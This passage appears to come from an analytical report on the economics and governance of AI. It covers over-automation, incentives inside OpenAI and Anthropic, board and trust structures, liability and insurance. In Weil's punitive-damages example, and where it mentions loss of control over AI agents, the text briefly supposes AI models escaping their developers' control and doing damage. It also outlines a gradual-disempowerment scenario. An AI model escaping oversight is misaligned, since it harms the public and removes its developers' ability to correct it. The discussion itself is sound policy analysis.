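With very many firms, each automates twice as much as they would choose together, and the lost sales cancel out the whole gain in profit. Automation can even leave firms worse off. If AI fitted into every job at no cost and each lost job cost the industry $40,000 in sales, ten firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each automates every job and ends up $5,000 worse off per job.

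Firms that use AI are also less able to restrain one another than the few companies that develop it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can pace themselves because each sees what the other has built, but a firm that uses AI can hardly observe how much office work a rival has automated. An agreement among only some firms achieves only part of the benefit. If five of the ten firms decided jointly, they would automate 52.5% of their jobs, and the other five would automate as much as before.

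The effect disappears if there is only one firm, because that firm bears all the lost sales itself. It also disappears if workers who lose their jobs recover all their income, since no sales are then lost. In the ten-firm example, a tax of $15,750 on each automated job would remove the effect by making each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not remove it, because neither changes whether automating one more job is profitable.

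If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. For example, if these workers earn 20% more than before, each automated job brings the industry $5,000 in extra sales, but the firm that automated it receives only $500 of that. Ten firms acting separately would automate 71% of their jobs, but would choose 80% if they decided together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this case is less likely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of income.

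The size of the effect depends on what happens to the money that firms save. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's product, and the $15,000 paid to the AI supplier does not return as sales either. If owners spend some of their profit on the product, the gap narrows. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls.

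A more basic objection is that the firms still produce as much as before, so lower demand only reduces the price. Customers who have kept their incomes can then buy more, and the calculation leaves out their gain. The calculation is therefore better evidence that firms can automate beyond the level that is best for them as a group than that society as a whole loses when they do.

Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a different reason for firms to automate too fast. They point out that firms ignore how automation cuts displaced workers' incomes early on, when these workers most need the money because they take a long time to find new jobs and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime.

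For example, automation might cost a worker $10,000 this year and bring them $12,000 next year. A worker who can borrow at 5% would gain overall, but one whose only source of credit is a card that charges 30% would lose, because repaying $10,000 would take $13,000. Firms that can borrow cheaply have no reason to take workers' higher borrowing costs into account.

This problem would arise even without competition between firms, but it would disappear if displaced workers could borrow freely. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that slowing automation would raise welfare by 4%, and that the gains would be important even where the government provides generous social insurance. They simulated automation in general, so the 4% is not an estimate for AI.

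### Many replacements that each make sense

Workers who lose their jobs to AI could lose influence as well as income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to keep them going. Consumer spending is around 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. People can also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. If AI takes over the work, strikes lose their force, and people who earn less have less to spend.

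Suppose 100 employers could each replace their staff with AI that is cheaper and better. After the first employer does so, workers at the other 99 can still strike, but once all 100 have done so, no one can. Each employer gains from replacing its own staff and causes only about a hundredth of the loss of bargaining power, which falls on workers everywhere. An employer that refused would lose business to the others.

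Kulveit and colleagues think people's losses of influence in different areas would reinforce one another. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do it.

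In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues believe this loss of influence could become permanent and even end in human extinction, without any AI system ever seizing power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the scenario where AI takes away people's influence, every feedback makes the danger worse, while opposition and conflict are missing. People who expect to lose influence may resist and so change what happens, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money.

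This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and propose ways to slow the process. Jedlička is right, though, that resistance could change its course. The employees' letter and the lawsuits of 2026 are examples, but they targeted a few developers. It is harder to organise against thousands of employers that each replace a few people. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

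Another reply is that earlier machines also replaced workers, yet labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century because people moved into new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may be able to do the new work too, since it competes with people across nearly all mental tasks. If AI cannot do that work, or if people prefer to deal with other people, their argument is much weaker.

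People may also keep their influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would not find this very reassuring, since governments have revoked the rights of people whose labour they still depended on. The right to vote is still a real obstacle to the process these researchers describe, and they do not estimate how likely that obstacle is to fail.

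### Experiments that other firms can copy

Adoption can also be too slow. The first firm to try AI for a particular job pays for the mistakes, and its competitors can copy whatever works. Suppose a trial costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a method that would save each firm in the industry $200,000. A firm that runs the trial expects to save $60,000, for a net loss of $40,000. If 20 firms could use the method, their combined expected savings would be $1.2 million, 12 times the cost of the trial. But each firm is better off waiting for another to pay for it.

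Innovators have the same problem when they keep only a small share of the value they create. The 20 firms could solve it by paying $5,000 each for a joint trial. A chain with four sites could solve it alone, because it would expect to save $240,000 by using the method at all four.

That may be one reason large firms use AI more than small ones. But Allen (2026) gives a simpler explanation in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. A firm with more operations and employees is more likely to use AI somewhere, even if AI has little effect on its business as a whole.

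Many small firms lack knowledge that a neighbour's trial could provide. In a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, 41% of small-business workers said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, according to MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. The survey did not measure how much firms learn from one another, so it does not show how far adoption falls below the ideal pace for this reason. Some firms may also be right to wait, because the tools are improving.

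Failed trials are valuable too. A firm that discovers that its AI system leaks customers' data could save others from the same mistake, but it has a reason to keep quiet. A subsidy that required firms to publish their results, including failures, would therefore do more good than one that only made AI cheaper.

### When patients or the public get the benefit

A hospital may pay for a tool that mostly benefits other people. Suppose a system that detects a disease earlier costs $300,000 a year. It saves the hospital $200,000 in staff time and saves patients $500,000 in lost earnings and care at home. The hospital would lose $100,000 a year by buying it, although the hospital and its patients together would gain $400,000.

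How the hospital earns money can make this worse. If earlier detection also prevents 40 admissions that would each have earned $2,500 in profit, the hospital loses another $100,000. The insurer saves money on the prevented admissions, so it has a reason to help pay for the system, but only if its patients stay with it long enough for it to see those savings.

Public agencies have a similar problem because their budgets leave out the time of the people they serve. Suppose a benefits office could buy an AI assistant for $1 million that would save its staff $400,000 worth of work and save 100,000 applicants two hours each, worth $3 million at $15 an hour. An office under pressure to cut spending would turn the assistant down because it costs more than the staff work it saves. Officials may also block useful AI for other reasons, such as fear of blame if something goes wrong.

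The same separation between buyer and beneficiary can lead to too much AI. A hospital would gain $100,000 by buying a $300,000 system that brought in $400,000 in extra bills, even if insurers paid those bills and patients got no benefit. The benefits office might buy a cheap chatbot that saved staff time but left applicants struggling for hours to get an answer. These figures are invented and illustrate only that whether buyers adopt too much or too little AI depends on who pays and who benefits.

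### What adoption rates can show

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American firms were using AI on 3 May 2026. The share had ranged from 17% to 20% since December, and between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. AI was used by 37% of firms with at least 250 employees and less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

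Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. Allen, writing for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them from the end of 2025.

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

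The differences arise mainly because most firms are small but most people work for large ones. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. If one firm had 910 employees and nine had ten each, and only the largest used AI, 10% of firms would use AI, but 91% of workers would work for a firm that did.

Reported adoption rates also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, but it now asks about any business function. The reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled with the change. Even the new version may miss many firms that use AI, because it is a single general question. The European Union's survey asks about eight specific technologies, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*.

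The choice of which firms to survey can affect the measured adoption rate even more. Goldman Sachs found an AI adoption rate of 86% among small businesses that had been through its training programme, but only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

Even an accurate count of the firms using AI would not show whether firms were adopting it too fast or too slowly. Suppose 20 of 100 firms use AI, which is the best number for society. If 15 of those firms do more harm than good by using it, and 15 of the others should be using it, the total is right but 30 firms have made the wrong choice. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same point about their model, in which sectors can adopt at the best overall speed but in the wrong order.

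Adoption rates also treat a firm that drafts advertisements with AI the same as one that lets AI decide who gets a loan. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used Census Bureau data from about 117,000 businesses to examine how firms use AI. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Just 2% of firms reported job cuts because of AI. Only about one in ten of the businesses contacted responded, so the figures could be off if AI users were more or less willing to answer than other firms.

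The small number of job cuts suggests that lost spending by displaced workers was still a minor problem in early 2026. But the problem could grow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to have cut jobs.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, even firms that ignore much of the damage would wait about 18 years before using the new technology. Real firms have adopted AI much sooner, which casts doubt on the example. They must expect larger gains, bear less of the harm, or believe that they can stop using AI if it goes wrong. All of these are plausible for a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, so its case for waiting is weak. The case is stronger for a bank that dismisses loan officers it could not easily replace.

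The firms that do not use AI are just as hard to judge. In an earlier Census survey, such firms most often said they did not use AI because it did not apply to their business (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*). A roofer who says this may be right, but he may also never have seen another roofer use AI to prepare an estimate. He would have to pay for a trial to find out whether it works.

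## Conflicts of interest inside AI companies

A company consists of people with different knowledge and goals, though the examples so far treat it as one decision-maker weighing one set of gains against one set of losses. The engineers who test a model know most about its faults. Managers hear what the engineers pass on, directors hear what managers tell them, and outside investors see the revenue and whatever else the company publishes. Each group also has its own rewards. Economists call the resulting conflicts between principals and agents "agency problems."

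### Shareholders lose at most their stake

Michael Jensen and William Meckling described one of these problems in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). The owners of a limited company keep what a project earns, but if it fails, they lose only what they invested. Once the company has borrowed money, its owners may gain by switching to a riskier project, because the lenders bear part of any loss.

With AI, accident victims can bear losses from a company's risks, as lenders do. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 billion and it must choose between two projects. The careful project earns a certain $20 billion. The risky one has a 90% chance of earning $40 billion and a 10% chance of causing $1,000 billion of damage. The damage would wipe out the shareholders' $100 billion, and other people would bear the remaining $900 billion.

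| Project | Shareholders expect, $ billion | Everyone together expects, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | +20 | +20 |
| Bold | 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = +26 | 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −64 |

Shareholders prefer the bold project, although it leaves everyone combined $84 billion worse off than the careful one. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or attaching conditions to the loan, but accident victims can't do the same because they have no contract with the company.

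Some shareholders would still choose the careful project. An index fund that owned 1% of the AI company and 1% of everything the accident would damage would expect to lose from the bold one. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders, because their jobs, reputations and savings often depend on one company. They can be too cautious. If the bold project could ruin only the company, it would be better for society too (26 against 20), but a chief executive who feared ruin might reject it.

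### When speed is measured and safety is not

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

Suppose an AI team has 40 hours a week to divide between building features and testing for dangers. It values both equally, and each extra hour on a task is worth $1 less to it than the hour before. Without a bonus, the team spends 20 hours on each. If the company pays a bonus of $10 for each hour of feature work, the team spends 25 hours on features and 15 on testing. With a $30 bonus, it spends only 5 hours on testing, even though nobody has told it to neglect safety and its members care about safety as much as before.

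Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should sometimes pay a fixed salary even when it could measure part of the work. The employer can also divide tasks so that the people who test a model get no bonus for shipping it. But a safety team that is blamed for every accident and gets no credit for useful releases has a reason to block models that would do more good than harm. Rewarding staff for high safety scores works only if the scores are hard to game.

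AI companies publish little about how they set bonuses, so there is no direct test of this model inside them. Revenue is easier to measure than safety. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, though thezvi described this as "not good growth". The closest equivalent for safety is an outside rating. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the rating organisation SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because a new version of its safety policy replaced measurable thresholds with more qualitative ones. Whatever the reason for the change, it made safety harder to measure, and Holmström and Milgrom expect people to neglect work that is hard to measure.

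### Staff who own shares

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares or options. Shares give staff a reason to care about the company's long-term value, including the damage an accident would do to it, but options can encourage them to take too much risk. For example, an option to buy a share for $100 will be worth $10 if a careful plan raises the share price to $110. A bold plan that is equally likely to take the price to $130 or $60 makes the option worth $15 on average, even though the average share price is lower, at $95.

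Owning shares also makes it expensive for employees to warn the public. If an employee has $5 million in shares and a public warning would lower the share price by 20%, the warning costs her $1 million, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the clause after the report, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by it. Nobody knows how many people kept quiet because of the clause.

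Resignations are also hard to interpret. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market* reported that several key executives had left OpenAI or stepped back, but gave no indication that safety was the reason. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. People who leave over safety may also be those least influenced by money, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how many colleagues share their worries.

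### OpenAI's nonprofit board

Until 2025, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and investors could not dismiss the directors. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Nearly all of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave way and reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned about safety left.

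OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff. The company was preparing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which gave employees a financial reason to want the crisis over. This does not show that they signed the letter calling for Altman's return for the money. The board had explained its decision poorly, and many employees may have thought the board was wrong. The directors also depended on management for information, and some later testified that Altman had misled them.

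Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose work Gioino describes, argue that directors who can override investors for the sake of a mission may defeat that mission. In their other example, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 not to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever, the owner, overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried thinks the OpenAI board similarly made the company less safe by removing Altman. This is plausible, since the board's allies lost their seats, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if the board had kept him. Fried and Reiter also have only three companies to study, including Anthropic.

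In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors. Under the conditions in Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings's statement of no objection, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, and the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release.

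These are strong powers, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Fried says Altman selected that board. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, so a costly delay reduces the value of its holding. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under this structure, but that decision would test the committee's independence only if the committee had stopped a release that management wanted.

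### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors may therefore weigh money against safety, unlike OpenAI's. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, so the other people affected cannot.

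Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. That majority depends on one seat that the trust does not control alone, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

| Seats on the board | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust |
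| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

Head Topics expects the founders to control the nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, among the committee's members. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the other three did not, the seventh director would decide. That director would need both sides' approval to be appointed, and the trust could not remove them without the committee's consent.

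Even the trust's nominal majority has been fragile. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes. Kreps left a month later, leaving three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the seat was still empty in early October. According to loops, the chief executive would usually break a tie under the company's charter at the time. For those months, Dario Amodei could therefore outvote the trust's directors if the other two sided with him.

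The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and has to act through the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It has a right to advance notice of some steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But outsiders could not judge what else the trust may see or block, because Anthropic had not published the trust's rules four days before it released the prospectus, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

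In June, before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried thinks this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable because trustees would avoid pushing investors too far. The switch also made the trust weakest when safety would cost investors the most. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, which moves this power from outside investors to insiders. Employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

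The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, which were worth about $27 billion at the first day's opening price of $111.50. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave him with about $5.5 billion. A 10% fall in the price would then cost him about $550 million and the causes he supports about $2.2 billion. The pledge weakens his selfish reason to raise the share price but gives him a charitable one.

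Fried says Anthropic's structure has not been tested. A real test would come if the trustees wanted to delay a profitable model and the founders wanted to release it.

### Employees and evaluators who see a danger

Directors can act only on dangers they hear about, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report them. Frontier model developers may not punish covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

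Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates on the investigation, and pass reports to the directors every quarter. Unlike in ordinary management channels, a manager with a release to protect cannot simply leave a report out.

However, the act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a danger while working on an ordinary product may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act also forbids retaliation but does not compensate for losses like the $1 million that the employee in the earlier example would lose when the share price fell. Courts have had less than a year to interpret it.

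Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as Amodei proposed in September, would see much of what employees see but would not own its shares. They could also reduce the multitasking problem by making safety easier to measure. But access alone would not let them stop a release or dismiss a manager. If the company chooses and pays them, they may soften their criticism to keep the work, as auditors sometimes do. They would have less reason to soften it if they had a fixed contract and could publish without the company's approval.

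### Revenue and the stock market

Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, counted about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Anthropic would find it hard to pay those bills during a long pause in development.

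Anthropic had enough money for a pause of some months, though. It held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share offering in November brought in about $79 billion more. The greater pressure is probably to keep growing fast enough to justify its share price and its commitments.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic loosened its safety policy several times as its valuation rose. The February 2026 version, which dropped the promise to pause, came out the same month the company raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The dates are documented, but the suggestion that money caused the changes is an inference. Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have coincided with an increase, and competition from other developers is another possible reason for the changes.

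OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company, valued at $852 billion, was under pressure to show that it could generate enough cash, and had introduced advertising and a cheaper subscription. It had also reportedly missed some internal targets for revenue and user growth. None of this shows that OpenAI cut its safety work to please investors, and its decision to hold back a model three months after the filing is some evidence against it.

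A listing also forces a company to disclose more. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that once a company is public "people are checking your balance sheet", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026). OpenAI said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. It may have meant only reorganising the business, but the statement fits the view that public investors limit what managers can do, for better or worse.

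### When companies are more careful than shareholders would like

Amodei has long argued that safety and profit go together. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he says that business customers want models they can control and understand, as does anyone who wants to avoid disaster. Five customers accounted for 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing the trust of even one could be expensive. Anthropic's prospectus also presents the company's mission as an advantage in recruiting, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. If safety-minded researchers would leave a careless company, even a chief executive who cared only about profit would spend something on safety.

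This argument works best for dangers that customers or staff can see. A bank wants a model that follows its instructions and keeps its data private. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop another user from building a weapon.

Founders' convictions can lead a company to do more than its customers demand. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors still bought the shares and bid them up 34% at the opening. They may have shared the company's aims, or they may have expected such decisions to cost them little.

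Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic's decision eleven days later to delay a training run is better evidence that it will resist such pressure than a statement of intent. The delay went further than thezvi had expected from the prospectus, which he took to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The founders held 50.1% of the votes, so they could delay the run without fearing that shareholders would vote them out.

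The same freedom can protect careless founders. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through special shares, and for years Meta's management resisted outside shareholders who called for more caution about children's safety at its annual meetings. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

A company also loses its founders' convictions when they leave. Anthropic's special voting share lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust would then have the most power over the company. Its members choose their own successors, and the current ones are a former central banker, a physicist and the heads of a health charity and a security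 think tank. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

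## Liability, insurance, taxes and safety rules as ways to make developers count harm to others

The law can give a developer reasons to count harm to others, whoever runs the company. Courts can make the developer pay damages, insurers can charge it more for taking risks, and governments can tax or forbid some of its activities.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

Liability makes whoever causes an accident compensate the victims. In Tan's model of the AI race, such a penalty slows developers, but a loss they all share does not. If victims always recovered their full losses, a firm would count harm to others as its own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines cases in which the harm exceeds everything the firm owns.

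Suppose a firm worth 100 has a 1% chance of causing harm of 10,000, and could halve that chance by spending 5. The precaution would lower the expected harm from 100 to 50. But the firm can lose no more than 100, so its own expected loss would fall only from 1 to 0.5. It therefore would not spend the 5.

The firm would take this precaution if it were worth more than 1,000, a tenth of the harm, because it would then save more in expected damages than the 5 the precaution costs. This assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Taking the precaution would then free the firm from liability altogether, so it would spend the 5 even if it were worth only 500.

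Under a negligence rule, however, once the firm has taken care, it has no reason to count the remaining 0.5% chance that victims lose 10,000. It would go ahead with a project that earned it 20, although the expected harm was 50. Strict liability would stop the project if the firm could pay in full. The law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for treating frontier AI in much the same way.

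In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay a bill of $20 billion, but that smaller private developers probably could not. That amount is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout was less sure about Anthropic, which has since built up reserves of $131 billion. Even those reserves are less than 0.03% of the loss in the earlier catastrophe example, so every developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages, for a disaster of that size.

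Even a rich developer pays only if somebody sues it and wins. A company whose systems fail after an attack may be unable to prove which AI model the attackers used, or that they needed it. Lawsuits also take years. A developer that expects to pay for 30% of the harm it causes, eight years later, and discounts the future at 5% a year, counts only about 20% of that harm. Its managers may count less, since many will have left by then. Liability could not make a developer pay for human extinction, because there would be no courts left.

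Liability can also make developers too careful. If the developer in that example had to pay for all the harm but still kept only 20 of the 400 in benefits, it would not release the model once the probability of catastrophe passed 0.004%. Releasing the model would still benefit society on balance up to a probability 20 times higher.

Mistakes by courts add to this problem. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that unpredictable verdicts discourage firms from entering a market or innovating, even where society would gain more than the firm. They suggest setting safety standards in advance and reducing penalties for firms that comply, or in some situations removing their liability.

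### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes that no court could compensate. He proposes that courts add punitive damages in cases of smaller harm, so that developers pay for the larger risk in advance.

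Suppose a model has a 10% chance of escaping its developer's control and doing $100 million of damage, and a 0.01% chance of escaping and doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million from the smaller accident and $1 billion from the larger one, but the developer could never pay $10 trillion. If a court would add $10 billion to the damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $1 billion (10% of $10 billion) and would have a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the danger.

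The damages would apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. A chatbot's bad legal advice probably would not meet this condition, but the attack on Hugging Face might, because better control over AI agents would make both another break-in and a larger disaster less likely.

One objection is that developers would prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a filter that stopped half of the small escapes would save the developer $500 million in expected punitive damages even if it did nothing to prevent the large one. Everyone would also lose the warnings that those small escapes provide. Weil accepts that this could happen, and wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the catastrophic risk rises and falls with the smaller harm. A court would need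 good technical evidence to apply this formula.

A jury would also need to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If it put the chance of the $10 trillion disaster at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the punitive damages would be $100 billion instead of $10 billion. Experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and a developer that feared an inflated estimate might abandon a useful model.

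Punitive damages of $10 billion would also bankrupt many small developers, so the judgment-proof problem would return. To address this, Weil proposes combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Weil's proposal suits dangers that usually appear first in a milder form, as loss of control over AI agents already has. It offers much less protection against, say, an engineered pandemic with no smaller outbreak before it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem,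 the risk that developers impose on others.

### What insurers can price

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to charge riskier firms more. Suppose an insurer covers the full 10,000 loss for the firm worth 100 and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is 100 without the precaution and 50 with it, so the firm saves 50 on its premium by spending 5 on the precaution. The firm will also go ahead with the project only if it earns more than 55, the total cost to everyone of the precaution and the remaining risk.

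The firm would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it would be paying 50 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who could cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never otherwise bear. Because people and firms in this position have little reason to insure fully, there is a case for making insurance compulsory.

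Compulsory insurance can make a firm less careful, however, if the insurer cannot see how much care the firm takes. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If training its operators better would not lower the premium, the utility may decide not to pay for the training. Without insurance, it would have $200 million at risk, and so some reason to pay. An insurer of AI developers could check whether a developer had run a particular test, but would find it harder to know whether managers took a worrying result seriously.

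Insurers also need accidents to be reasonably independent of one another. If each of 1,000 firms has a separate 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, an insurer covering them all expects ten claims, totaling $1 million, and will receive more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If the firms all use the same AI model and the risk is instead a 1% chance of a flaw that hits them all, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Because it must keep that $100 million available, it will charge much more than the average loss or refuse to offer cover.

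Risks without precedent are even harder to price. Trout compares several past disasters and finds that insurers priced the risks they recognised fairly well, but badly mispriced those they had not imagined. Life insurers, who model epidemics, coped with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and afterwards Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

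An AI catastrophe falls between these cases. People have described it in detail, so insurers would not be completely surprised, but they have no record of losses to calculate a premium from.

### The nuclear precedent and AI insurance so far

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 clarified who would be liable for an accident, required plants to carry insurance and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects each reactor and can add a surcharge to its premium.

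The pool of nuclear insurers seems to have judged the risk well. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

Since 1975, the Price-Anderson Act has required every US reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers, which gives each operator a financial stake in the others' safety. But the act also caps the industry's total liability, so operators have little financial reason to count harm above the cap. The cap subsidizes a dangerous technology, though without it the public might not have had the electricity these plants produce.

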